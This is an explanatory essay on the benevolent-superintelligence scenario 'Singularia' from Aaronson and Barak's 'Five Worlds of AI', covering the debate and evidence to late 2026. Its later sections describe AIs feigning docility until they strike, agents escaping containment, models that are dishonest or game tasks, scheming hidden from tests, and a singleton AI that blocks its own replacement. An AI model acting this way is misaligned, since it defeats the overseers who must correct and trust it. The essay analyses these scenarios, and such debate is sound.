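# Singularia: the benevolent superintelligence scenario in Aaronson and Barak's "Five Worlds of AI"

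## The essay and its five futures

Singularia is an imagined future in which artificial intelligence (AI) far surpasses the people who built it, no longer needs them, and treats them kindly anyway. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak coined the name in *Five Worlds of AI*, an essay they published on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized, on 27 April 2023. They also described four other futures (AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse) and declined to assign a probability to any of the five. They wanted to make the assumptions behind each one explicit, hoping to ground the debate about AI's risks.

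Aaronson and Barak both come from theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently. Both have also worked for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2022 Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to think about the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He was still a visiting scientist there when the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him, about two weeks before the essay came out. In May 2024 he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his leave would end that summer, after two years, and that OpenAI was splitting up his team, Superalignment, which worked on keeping superintelligence safe. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in practically every intellectual task. Barak joined OpenAI later than Aaronson. By early 2024 Aaronson was calling him an OpenAI colleague, and in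 2026 Barak describes himself as both a Harvard professor and a member of the company's alignment team. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people want or value.

### The model: five worlds of complexity theory

The essay opens by joking that AI, despite incredible progress, still lags behind the theoretical computer science of the 1990s in one crucial respect: nobody has described five worlds for it and given them whimsical names. Russell Impagliazzo did this for complexity theory in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995). Barak had long been fond of that paper. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions that Barak had just brought it up in a comment. In 2009 he helped organise a workshop on the paper, where Aaronson met his future wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz.

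Complexity theorists sort problems by how much work it takes to solve them. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* uses the example of packing for a trip. If a friend packs your suitcases, you can quickly check that nothing is missing, but finding an arrangement that fits may take you many attempts. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

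A yes or no answer to that question leaves out much of what matters in practice, especially for cryptography, which needs problems that are hard for an eavesdropper but not for the person who set them. In a later interview, Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds* (2024), Impagliazzo summarized his scheme as two questions, whether there are hard problems and whether there are hard puzzles, where a puzzle is a problem designed with an answer in mind. In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or nearly so, and none of these problems is hard. In Heuristica, hard cases exist but are hard to find. Pessiland has many hard problems but no hard puzzles, so the difficulty can't be used to keep secrets. Minicrypt has hard puzzles, which are enough for digital signatures and for private codes between people who already share a secret. In Cryptomania, two strangers can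 agree on a secret even while an eavesdropper listens to everything they say.

Impagliazzo illustrated this with a Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate his pupil, the young mathematician Gauss, in front of the class. In Algorithmica, Grouse cannot succeed. In Pessiland, he can stump Gauss but cannot produce the answer himself. In Cryptomania, he and a pet student can choose a problem by talking aloud in class, and Gauss cannot solve it even though he has heard the whole conversation.

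Each of these worlds corresponds to a mathematical conjecture, and exactly one of them has always described our world, even if no one ever finds out which. Aaronson and Barak admit that their own worlds are different, because AI's impact depends on discoveries, laws and social arrangements as well as the limits of computation. Humanity could end up in a mixture of the five or in a world that none of them describes, or it could move from one to another over time.

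Aaronson and Barak understate another difference between their worlds and Impagliazzo's. They say that, like Impagliazzo, they will not try to be exhaustive. But Impagliazzo wrote that his conditions, a few caveats aside, "will basically cover all eventualities". He also set out what a mathematician would have to prove to show that we live in each of his worlds, while Aaronson and Barak give no such test for theirs.

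### The decision tree

What they supply is a flow chart, which takes the reader to one of the five worlds in at most three steps.

If AI fizzles, the tree ends at AI-Fizzle, a future in which AI still changes some things but disappoints by the standards of 2023. The essay compares this outcome to nuclear power, which once seemed to promise limitless energy but decades later had mostly not delivered it. AI could fizzle for political reasons, or because each gain in performance and reliability requires so much more data and computation that humans remain more dependable and energy-efficient for most jobs.

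If AI does not fizzle and civilization recognizably continues, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the scientific, industrial or information revolutions. The two scenarios of this kind, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, differ in whether the result is good. In Futurama it mostly is. AI systems do much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, prove hard theorems and pass for human in conversation, and people get used to it, much as they got used to losing to computers at chess. The systems remain tools. They sometimes do harm, nearly always because somebody was careless or malicious, but on the whole they reduce poverty and widen access to food, healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies use similar technology for surveillance, a tiny elite grows rich while masses of people lose their jobs, and the powerful no longer depend on human subordinates, who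 could once refuse or subvert an order.

In the branch where civilization does not recognizably continue, AI no longer needs data, hardware or energy from humans to grow stronger at an ever-increasing pace. AIs develop new science, improve their own intellects and pursue goals in the physical world. Aaronson and Barak liken them to an alien civilization, or to a new species that stands to us as we stood to *Homo erectus*. The good outcome is Singularia, where the AIs behave "like benevolent gods", solve people's material problems and give them unlimited abundance. The bad one is Paperclipalypse, named after the standard example of a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. In that world humans go extinct, as the Neanderthals did, either because the AIs are hostile to them or because the AIs are indifferent and kill everyone as a by-product.

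| World | What AI can do | Tool or agent | Who causes the harm | How people fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Replaces or assists some workers; too costly or unreliable for many jobs | Tool | Nobody on a large scale | Much as before, somewhat more productive |
| Futurama | Much expert work, in some fields better than any human | Tool | Careless or malicious people | Better off on the whole |
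| AI-Dystopia | Much the same as in Futurama | Tool | Governments, companies and a small elite | Most are watched, poorer and less able to resist |
| Singularia | Improves itself without human help | Agent | Nobody; the AIs are benevolent | Unlimited material abundance |
| Paperclipalypse | Improves itself without human help | Agent | The AIs | Extinct |

Singularia and Futurama are both happy outcomes, but they differ in how capable the AI is. In Futurama, people use AI to improve their lives, while in Singularia, AI has outgrown people and improves their lives on its own initiative. Singularia and Paperclipalypse have equally powerful and independent AIs, and differ only in how those AIs treat people. Aaronson and Barak take half a sentence to explain why the AIs in Singularia are kind, attributing it either to careful design or to the AIs' human origins.

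The tree also shows why people who worry about AI so often talk past one another. A commenter called matt observed under the essay that one camp is debating Futurama versus AI-Dystopia while the other is debating Singularia versus Paperclipalypse, and each assumes that its own branch of the tree is the right one.

### Gaps in the scheme

The most useful criticism in the comment thread came from a reader signing as Malcolm S. He began by saying that the essay lacked a future in the style of the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. In such a future, civilization changes dramatically and fairly fast, and whether the change is good overall is a matter of opinion. Aaronson replied that he and Barak had allowed for this. They had written that some people might call a future Futurama while others called the same future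 AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether modern industrial society is a triumph or a disaster.

Malcolm S was not satisfied and drew a grid to explain why. He scored each world from 0 to 2 for how much changes and from −2 to +2 for how good the change is.

| Value of the change | No change (0) | Moderate change (1) | Large change (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good (+2) | | | Singularia |
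| Moderately good (+1) | | Futurama | |
| Neutral (0) | AI-Fizzle | | *(the gap)* |
| Moderately bad (−1) | | AI-Dystopia | |
| Very bad (−2) | | | Paperclipalypse |

The room for disagreement that Aaronson pointed to is all in the middle column. The right-hand column has a heaven and a hell, with nothing between them at (2,0), where Malcolm S would put Hanson's future and many others. Malcolm S thought Hanson considered that position far likelier than either extreme, and he increasingly agreed, though *The Age of Em* itself had not persuaded him. Aaronson did not answer him in the thread.

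It is a good objection. On the grid, the five worlds lie along two straight lines that start at AI-Fizzle and spread apart, one rising through Futurama to Singularia and the other falling through AI-Dystopia to Paperclipalypse. So the scheme assumes, though Aaronson and Barak never say so, that the further AI goes, the more extreme the result must be for people.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly commentary on AI, argued for that assumption a week after the essay appeared. He agreed that outcomes on this side of the tree are close to all-or-nothing, because once AIs decide what happens to the world's matter and energy, most of the arrangements they might choose have no place for human beings. He thought stories in which they keep a few of us as pets, or preserve the Earth as a museum, came from our wish for a tolerable ending. His argument may be right about AIs that care nothing for people,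 but it is much less convincing about AIs that care a little, or that care about us in a way we would not have chosen. Readers in the comment thread suggested several outcomes between the two extremes. One, fred, imagined AIs that leave for space, taking the rare earth minerals and destroying every chip factory, so that humanity carries on with the technology of 1920. Another, Nikola, pointed to one of the physicist Max Tegmark's twelve AI futures, in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around who feel like zoo animals. Humanity survives in both scenarios, but it is hard to call either one Singularia.

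The physicist John Preskill pointed out a different gap, asking where the world is in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson named it Cyborgia and fitted it inside the existing worlds. Anyone who would find such a life heavenly should probably count it as part of Singularia, anyone who would find it hellish as part of AI-Dystopia, and everybody else as part of Futurama. He responded similarly to a reader who mentioned Obfustopia, a world of even stronger cryptography that researchers have added to Impagliazzo's five, asking whether it was just a hyper-Cryptomania. This is harmless in complexity theory, because a mathematical statement defines the boundary of each world no matter how the world is subdivided. Cyborgia has no such boundary. Aaronson's answer assigns a single technology to three of the five worlds according to the observer's taste, even though two of those worlds are supposed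 to differ in what AI can do. Cyborgs also complicate the definition of Singularia, which depends on how the AIs treat people, because it is no longer clear who is treating whom if the two have merged.

### How sharp the borders are

Aaronson did not think the borders between the scenarios were sharp. A commenter called bystander had argued that AIs, like everything else, will always need physical inputs, so any real revolution would belong under Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Aaronson replied by asking whether the scenarios weren't all points on a continuum, with a sufficiently extreme Futurama being "effectively a Singularia" and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia being effectively the Paperclipalypse. When he joined OpenAI in 2022, he had similarly described worries about biased algorithms and worries about superhuman AI as two ends of a continuum, and regretted the hostility between the people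 who held them.

Bystander granted the point only for people without power, to whom a severe dystopia and an apocalypse may feel much alike. Preventing one would require completely different actions from preventing the other.

Aaronson's continuum is plausible enough as a description of how well people live, since abundance comes in degrees. But people direct the AI in Futurama, however rich it makes them, and no longer do in Singularia. They must lose control at some point between the two, and Aaronson and Barak do not say where or how. This step is hard to see in the tree because its second question combines how capable AI becomes with whether it remains a tool. The tree therefore has no place for a superintelligence that people keep under their control, although Tegmark's list includes one, the "enslaved god". Mowshowitz also noticed the omission but approved of it, because he found it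 very difficult to see how people would keep control of such a system for long.

Another reader, Daniel Paleka, objected that Aaronson and Barak had picked five representative worlds that lie far apart, which makes the categories look well separated when they may not be. Two histories that differ only in one person's decision could end in opposite outcomes. A reader called jonathan preferred to think of low, medium and high capability as phases that humanity will pass through in turn unless it decides to stop. On that view, Futurama is a stage before either Singularia or Paperclipalypse, and it matters mainly for which of them it leads to. Aaronson and Barak allow that humanity may shift between worlds, but they present the worlds as five separate endpoints of a tree, which does not encourage that reading.

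In the comments, Barak suggested that changes in economic output might distinguish AI-Fizzle from Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and those two from Singularia and Paperclipalypse. This would help place a world on the horizontal axis of Malcolm S's grid, but it would not distinguish Futurama from AI-Dystopia or Singularia from Paperclipalypse.

### The names

Some of the debate over names is banter. One reader proposed "Fizzlandia" for AI-Fizzle, and Aaronson liked it. Another, JimV, complained that the world of the television series *Futurama* is not that great, because Richard Nixon's head rules the Earth and a killer robot Santa attacks every Christmas. Aaronson replied that it is clearly not a dystopia either, and that it seems a lot like the present socially, politically and economically.

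Mowshowitz thought *Futurama* was a fair name for a world where AI fizzled, because the series, as he sees it, imagines a year 3000 that has robots and space travel but is otherwise just like the year 2000. Even if AI models got little better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, he expected that people building on them would produce a change as large as the industrial revolution, which is what Aaronson and Barak mean by Futurama. He also thought that if civilization is still recognizable a long time from now, AI must have stalled somewhere. He would therefore fold AI-Fizzle into the middle of the tree and call the good version Futurama and the bad one Dystopia. He summed up Singularia simply as the Culture, the civilization of humans and benevolent machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels.

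He liked the name Paperclipalypse least, because it suggests that the danger comes from a machine with one silly goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, had already objected to this in the comment thread. Yudkowsky wrote that paperclips were only ever a stand-in for any goal whose fulfilment we would find worthless, and that an AI with thousands of small desires could be just as deadly as one with a single goal. Barak answered, correctly, that the essay presents the single weird goal as the "canonical depiction" of this future and not as the only route to it, but the name leaves a stronger impression than that qualification.

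Mowshowitz proposed splitting Paperclipalypse in two. In what he called the Void, nothing of value survives. In Codeville, humanity is gone, but the AIs that replaced it are doing something we might have cared about. He did not think Codeville made our replacement acceptable. Isaac Grosof, one of the first to comment on the essay, was more willing to accept it. He thought Singularia should mean a future full of beings with interesting and joyous lives, whether or not any of them are human. Aaronson and Barak define their scenarios by what happens to humans, so a galaxy of flourishing machines that had wiped us out would count as a Paperclipalypse.

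## What has to be true for Singularia to happen

Singularia depends on two assumptions. The first, also part of Paperclipalypse, is that AI outgrows its dependence on people. The second, unique to Singularia, is that such AIs treat people well. As of late 2026, there is a good deal of evidence about the first but very little about the second.

### Capability

The capability assumption is that AI can operate without human data or human-provided hardware and energy, improve itself at a rising pace, produce new science, and pursue goals in the physical world. In Singularia, AI has broken out of what Aaronson and Barak call the "current paradigm," in which greater capability takes ever more data and computation.

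AI has made the most progress on the requirement that it produce new science. In 2023 Aaronson told a commenter that training data might be a fundamental bottleneck. AI companies were already feeding their models nearly the whole public internet, and perhaps no amount of computation would take a model beyond recombining the ideas it found there. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had worked on with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

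A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one already stated in Mathlib, the standard Lean library of mathematics, so Alpöge could not have proved something subtly easier. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several independently written checkers accepted it. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), nobody yet understood the proof.

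It would be odd to call an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis mixing and matching, but we could not tell from it whether we are heading for Singularia or Futurama. AI also proves hard theorems in Futurama, and mathematics, unlike most science, needs no laboratory.

The same proof suggests that AI has only partly overcome its dependence on human data. Alpöge's code builds directly on Mathlib, which human mathematicians wrote. But a proof checker can verify a model's work without a human-written answer, so this kind of feedback is not limited by the amount of text on the internet. Few other subjects have a comparable way to check answers.

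The evidence on self-improvement is harder to interpret. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence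 that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge how well it supports the estimate.

Even taken at face value, a doubling doesn't meet the essay's condition of an ever-increasing pace. Going from one unit of progress a year to two is a single increase. An ever-increasing pace would continue to four and then eight, which requires each generation of models to speed up research by more than the last one did. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but only looked a year ahead. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), it also thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. AI is helping to improve AI, probably a lot, but it is still working alongside many human researchers.

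Judging by what Barak wrote in July 2026, the requirement about hardware and energy is unmet. In *All Watched Over*, a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he said that increasing intelligence still takes ever more computing, data and power, and that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. This is almost exactly the paradigm that he and Aaronson had said AI would need to break out of.

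In 2023 the commenter bystander dismissed Singularia because it required a free lunch. Aaronson replied that multicellular life, hominids, agriculture and steam engines had each created a world that still had limits, but different ones. He was right that Singularia's AIs could still need resources, but they would have to supply themselves, which in practice means running the mines, chip factories and power stations, along with whatever machines repair them. People can still cut off the supply to today's AIs, which nobody could do in Singularia. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), another July post on Windows on Theory, Barak imagines job losses turning the public against AI, which slows the construction of data centres and leaves the companies short of computing power.

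AIs now pursue goals at length, though mostly on computers. Barak gives the example of an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Even a summary of its reasoning took up 125 pages. AI agents have also broken out of the environments meant to contain them. The physical world has changed less. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson mentions that he still unloads his own dishwasher.

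### Aaronson on the Singularity

Aaronson mentions the dishwasher in a post of 15 September 2026, where he declares that "the Singularity has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed." Singularia is named after the Singularity, an older term for a runaway transformation of the world by self-improving AI. In 2023, when a reader asked which of the five worlds the present most resembled, Aaronson answered that it was AI-Fizzle by definition, or perhaps Futurama or AI-Dystopia for anyone more impressed by the rate of progress.

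In 2026, Aaronson argues that it is intellectually dishonest to change the test for when to panic about AI once AI has passed it. Twenty years earlier, he recalls, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents started breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and when AIs solved one of the Clay Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By 2026 both had happened. An OpenAI model had just settled a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, using at least $15 million or so of computing. If he sent the news of the past few weeks back to 2006, he argues, his younger self would say that it looked like the beginning of a Singularity.

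This is a fair complaint about moving goalposts, but the test measures how surprised a sceptic of 2006 would be, and Futurama would surprise that sceptic just as much. It does not show that AI can do without human hardware, or that it soon will. Aaronson concludes that the rest of our lives will depend on how well we direct AI's power toward human flourishing, which assumes that people are still doing the directing, as they no longer are in Singularia. He does not claim that the AIs will be kind. He writes that uncertainty about the future is still enormous, and that Yudkowsky was right about what the greatest challenge of our lifetimes would be.

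### Kindness by accident

John Lawrence Aspden, another commenter on the 2023 essay, asked how likely we were to reach Singularia by luck, since nobody knows how to get there on purpose. The essay allows for getting there through either careful design or the AIs' human origins, and most of the argument in the comments was about human origins.

Yudkowsky, who objected to the paperclip caricature, also argued that giving an AI richer goals would not help. He imagines a trained AI that reflects on itself and ends up with a thousand desires. Nine hundred are easy to satisfy fully, but for the other hundred, more is always better. The AI satisfies the nine hundred with few resources and uses everything else, eventually including the nearby galaxies, for the hundred. If none of its desires amounts to people living happily, it leaves nothing for us. Yudkowsky thinks goals that include people living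 happily are so rare among those machine learning might accidentally produce that we should not expect to get one by chance.

He is right that complexity alone protects nobody, but his argument depends on his claim about rarity, which he asserts without much support. If concern for people were one of the nine hundred desires that take few resources to satisfy, the AI could look after us and still have almost all of the galaxies left over. His argument therefore requires that the concern be missing altogether or present in a form we would hate. A reader, Shion Arita, also questioned the hundred insatiable desires. Humans may want to fill the universe because natural selection shaped us to replicate, and it is not obvious that training puts any similar pressure on an AI.

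Jisk, defending Yudkowsky, argued that goals nobody has chosen will be random, and that random goals will be all-encompassing. Ilio answered with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is picked. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the procedure, and nobody in the thread had specified one for goals.

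Barak asked why an AI would want to destroy us at all. He pointed out that most people would recoil from any goal that used up the whole Earth, and that humanity has slowly learned to preserve other species. He considered two reasons why AIs might be different and rejected both. The first is that AIs are produced by optimization, which might leave them obsessed with whatever was optimized. Barak answered that models trained only to predict the next word pick up many other abilities. The second is that an AI might foresee the future well enough to know it would never need us. Barak thought the future too uncertain for that, however intelligent the AI. Even an AI that could see centuries ahead would presumably want to survive beyond them, much as Harvard has to manage its endowment carefully because it intends to last. Such an AI would keep its options open, and Barak thought it very unlikely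 that an intelligent carbon-based lifeform would never be useful.

The reply about next-word prediction shows that training on a narrow target can produce broad abilities, but it is little evidence of what an AI with those abilities would want. The argument from uncertainty is better, but a commenter called Paul found a weakness in it. An AI that wanted to keep the option of having humans around could do so with a small zoo, or with a DNA bank and the means to print flesh. Either would suit it better than a free civilization, because free humans might build a rival AI. Paul's objection seems decisive against using Barak's argument to get to Singularia. At most, prudence gives an AI a reason to keep some of us, or our DNA, and the benevolence assumption requires much more.

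In a later comment, Barak asked whether we would destroy a small island if we found *Homo erectus* still living there. We probably would not, but that answer relies on human decency, which is what is in question. Leaving an island alone also falls short of giving its inhabitants unlimited abundance. Tyson, another commenter, thought that an AI with thoroughly human morals might care about us roughly as much as people care about domestic chickens.

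### Do bad outcomes outnumber good ones?

A reader called lewikee worried that anyone who saw five worlds without probabilities would assume each had a 20% chance. He thought it uncontroversial that, without a lot of alignment work, nearly all the futures on the branch that includes Singularia would be Paperclipalypses, because there are so many more ways for a self-developing AI to end up with values that don't overlap with ours.

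Aaronson replied that it was uncontroversial only if you pictured a superintelligence as a more or less random draw from the space of possible ones. He drew a comparison with Boolean functions in complexity theory, which take a string of *n* bits and return one bit. Almost all such functions are so patternless that they need circuits whose size grows exponentially with *n*. The functions people care about, such as whether one number is larger than another, usually have small circuits. Anyone who judged Boolean functions by sampling them at random would conclude that computers were nearly useless. AIs that people build, or that evolve from those AIs, may be just as unusual. In that case, Aaronson said, we are back to Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign well-founded probabilities.

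That is a good answer to the counting argument, and Aaronson was careful not to claim more for it. If the draw isn't random, we can't judge how likely the bad outcomes are by counting them, but that doesn't make the good ones likely.

Lewikee then made a stronger argument. He said he had been thinking all along of the AIs that humans are likely to create. He worried that an AI able to rewrite itself has no reason to keep the rules we started it with. Natural selection shaped humans, and we ended up with a love of music that would have been hard to predict. He compared our position to pointing a car west, tying the steering wheel in place, putting a brick on the accelerator and expecting the car to keep going west.

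Aaronson objected that a car doesn't know it is about to hit a tree, whereas an AI would start out knowing the whole intellectual output of humanity. He added that experience with language models so far suggested many aspects of alignment get easier as the models get smarter, since you can tell a model how to behave and it understands you. When a commenter named Nick brought up Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which easily fell into unwanted personas, Aaronson qualified his claim, saying that alignment gets easier to the extent that the AI better understands what you want, but harder to the extent that any failure does more damage. He admitted to switching back and forth between this view and Yudkowsky's, as people do between the two animals in the duck-rabbit drawing.

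An AI surely has to understand people to treat them well, but understanding is not enough, because the AIs of Paperclipalypse would understand us too. "Five Worlds of AI" describes them pretending to be docile tools until the right moment to strike, and they could hardly do that without knowing very well what people want to see.

Lewikee's car is also harder to dismiss than Aaronson made it sound, because the capability assumption requires the kind of self-rewriting that might send the AI off course. Each round of self-improvement takes the AI further from the human origins that are supposed to make it kind. Barak took up a version of this problem in his 2030 post, where he treats successive generations of AI as one continuous process whose misalignment changes over time according to some differential equation. The simplest example is d*m*/d*t* = *km*, where *m* is the amount of misalignment.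 Misalignment shrinks towards zero if *k* is negative, grows exponentially if *k* is positive, and stays the same only if *k* is exactly zero. Barak finds it hard to believe that *k* will be exactly zero. He is optimistic that effort and investment can make misalignment shrink without new discoveries, but he says that this remains to be seen.

### Kindness by design

If we can't leave a superintelligence's kindness to chance, somebody has to design it to be kind. A design that only partly succeeds could be worse than none. Christopher, a commenter, pointed out that an AI whose goals are based on human beings, but not quite correctly, might keep us alive in order to drug us in tiny cages or make us box forever.

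Barak's own idea of careful design doesn't aim at Singularia. The third of his *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published on Windows on Theory in January 2025, is that alignment "is not about loving humanity". He wants AI to comply with a written specification. It should follow the text exactly where the text is clear, and elsewhere follow its spirit as a jury of ordinary people would understand it. It should turn to moral principles only where the specification has gaps. Barak accepts that this rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who broke protocol in 1983 by not reporting an apparent nuclear attack that turned out to be a false alarm. He thinks this loss is acceptable because people should write the rules and decide when to break them. He does not want an AI that reasons that a benevolent AI dictatorship is best for humanity.

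A superintelligence built to this plan would be a very powerful tool. Whether it led to something like Futurama or AI-Dystopia would depend on who wrote the specification, and Barak concedes that somebody could write one instructing it to do maximum harm. In Singularia, AIs look after people on their own initiative, and his proposal is designed to prevent that kind of initiative. The proposal is also still a research goal, because he says nobody yet knows how to make AIs comply as reliably as high-stakes uses would demand.

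Barak's sixth thought, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, also departs from the 2023 essay. The essay treats "the AIs" as a group that is either kind to us or not, while Barak now argues that the outcome depends on relative power. With its nuclear weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a pariah state because others are stronger. Similarly, humanity can survive a hostile superintelligence as long as the people defending against it have more machine intelligence on their side. He grants that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us, we would be doomed.

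If Barak is right, humanity could survive without every AI being benevolent. But the defenders would still need superintelligences that reliably follow instructions, so alignment would still have to work for a large enough share of AIs. The argument is also strongest if AIs fail independently. If similar training gives most of them the same hidden flaw, the defenders' AIs might fail just as the attackers' AIs turn hostile.

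### What good behaviour can't tell us

Barak's case for optimism in July 2026 is that today's AI failures are of a limited kind, which he calls "bounded misalignment". Models are sometimes dishonest, disobey instructions or game their tasks, but these failures usually have something to do with the task. A model might satisfy the letter of a request and ignore its purpose, or break common-sense limits to finish the task. By and large, it does not pretend to do one thing while secretly working towards an unrelated goal of its own. One AI can therefore monitor another without the two joining forces. In a discussion of the post, Barak said he would change his mind if models showed the same persistent long-term goals in whatever role people gave them, such as worker or monitor.

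Barak presents this as an impression and offers no proof. He also acknowledges that models may already be scheming and hiding it well. Scheming is difficult to test for, and he expects testing to get harder as models become stronger and more aware of their situation. A model that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well whether or not it means us well. He proposes monitoring models throughout training, hoping to catch any scheming before they are skilled enough to hide it.

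Even if that works and every model passes honestly, the models tested would still depend on people for electricity and chips, and people could still retrain them or switch them off. The benevolence assumption is about AIs that need nothing from us and that we could not stop. No test today can put a model in that position, though a test might persuade it that it was there. A model that faithfully does what people ask has shown that it is obedient, which is what Barak wants from it, but Singularia requires AIs to remain kind when nobody is giving them orders.

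## What life in Singularia would be like, and whether it would be good

Aaronson and Barak wrote only a few lines about daily life in Singularia. The AIs give people unlimited abundance and "presumably virtual-reality adventures of our choosing". They joke that, as in the film *The Matrix*, the AIs may discover that humans need some conflict, in which case we will live in a simulation of the Twitter of 2020 and mock each other all day. In the comments, Aaronson hoped AI could eventually meet everyone's material needs "as a rounding error", so that jobs would disappear and people would have only hobbies and vocations. When a reader asked which world he preferred, he asked whether he could visit Futurama and Singularia before choosing.

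### A god who answers prayers

Aaronson gave a more definite picture in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, a talk he posted on 12 February 2026. An MIT student group had asked him for his optimistic vision of the future. He warned the students that optimism wasn't really his specialty and that his friends who are terrified of AI are probably right to be, but he thought some possible outcomes were extremely good. He said that people have prayed for health, long life, freedom and justice for millennia, and God has been slow to respond. In his view, a superintelligence aligned with human values would be a god that people had built to answer those prayers. It would provide for material needs and leave everyone free to pursue family, friendship, competition, art or exploration.

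The superintelligence would not let people harm each other, curtail each other's freedoms, or build a bad AI capable of overthrowing it. Aaronson calls the superintelligence a singleton, a single agent powerful enough to prevent any rival from arising.

The 2023 essay left all of this open. It refers to AIs in the plural and doesn't mention government, so people in Singularia might keep their parliaments and courts while the AIs supply the goods. In the 2050 talk, one AI rules, at least to the extent of enforcing the three prohibitions, and nobody can vote it out.

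The first prohibition resembles existing law, but the second is much harder to apply. Parents, schools and religious communities all curtail people's freedom, and the AI would have to decide which of them may continue. SimonK, a reader of the 2023 essay, described a difficult case in which AI medicine lets people live and stay fertile for centuries. Secular people put off having children, while religious conservatives, who feel a duty to have large families, raise up to fifty each. After a few centuries the conservatives are an overwhelming majority and claim the democratic right to tell everyone else how to live. The AI can limit births, which violates religious freedom, let the majority rule, or overrule the majority forever. Each option seems to restrict someone's freedom. Abundance also can't be unlimited if the population doubles every generation, because the population would grow about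 a thousandfold in ten generations.

The third prohibition makes the arrangement permanent. The AI itself presumably judges which rivals are bad, and it could block even a better AI that people wanted to put in its place, because that AI would also be capable of overthrowing it. Aaronson's singleton prevents wars between AIs, but it also rules out Barak's defence, in which people's own AIs outmatch a hostile one. If its makers got its values slightly wrong, nobody could correct the mistake.

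### Being needed for nothing

Aaronson himself raises the most obvious objection, that if the AI does everything, people no longer build or defend civilization, and he and his students no longer discover anything. He agrees that this would be a loss, but asks how many people civilization needs for those things today. Most people already find meaning in family, community, food and music, he suggests, so perhaps he and the remaining few should "just get over" themselves. Given the realistic alternatives, he would accept such a future "in a heartbeat".

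This is a good answer to scientists, but it understates the loss. Few people make scientific discoveries, while a great many do work that others need, as nurses, bus drivers or teachers. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman separates the loss of discovery from the loss of service. He more or less agrees with Aaronson about discovery. If we learned that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, he argues, Fleming's life would be no worse, because Fleming relieved great suffering on Earth and the alien didn't. Lederman takes the loss of service more seriously. He thinks that working to meet other people's needs makes one's own life go well, and machines that met every important need would end that work.

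He still thinks such a world could be better overall. Most work is pretty bad for the people who do it, and he finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it takes away your chance to be a hero. He feels something closer to grief, which he compares to mourning the decline of the dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live. Those dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. It is reasonable to mourn them, but even the old people there don't want to go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal.

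Lederman looks for purpose in what the philosopher Bernard Suits called games, "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", such as running a marathon or learning a piano piece. A commenter, Jason Polak, thought this view was sheltered, arguing that most people need objectives beyond games. Lederman replied that academics, who love their jobs, may be worse than most at finding meaning elsewhere. Readers of Aaronson's May 2026 post, *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, were also divided. One reader, Bud, saw himself "shriveling into nothing". Another, Hyman Rosen, who is retired and spends his time playing video games, reading and doing what his wife tells him to do, wrote that people need to be relevant only to themselves, their families and their neighbours.

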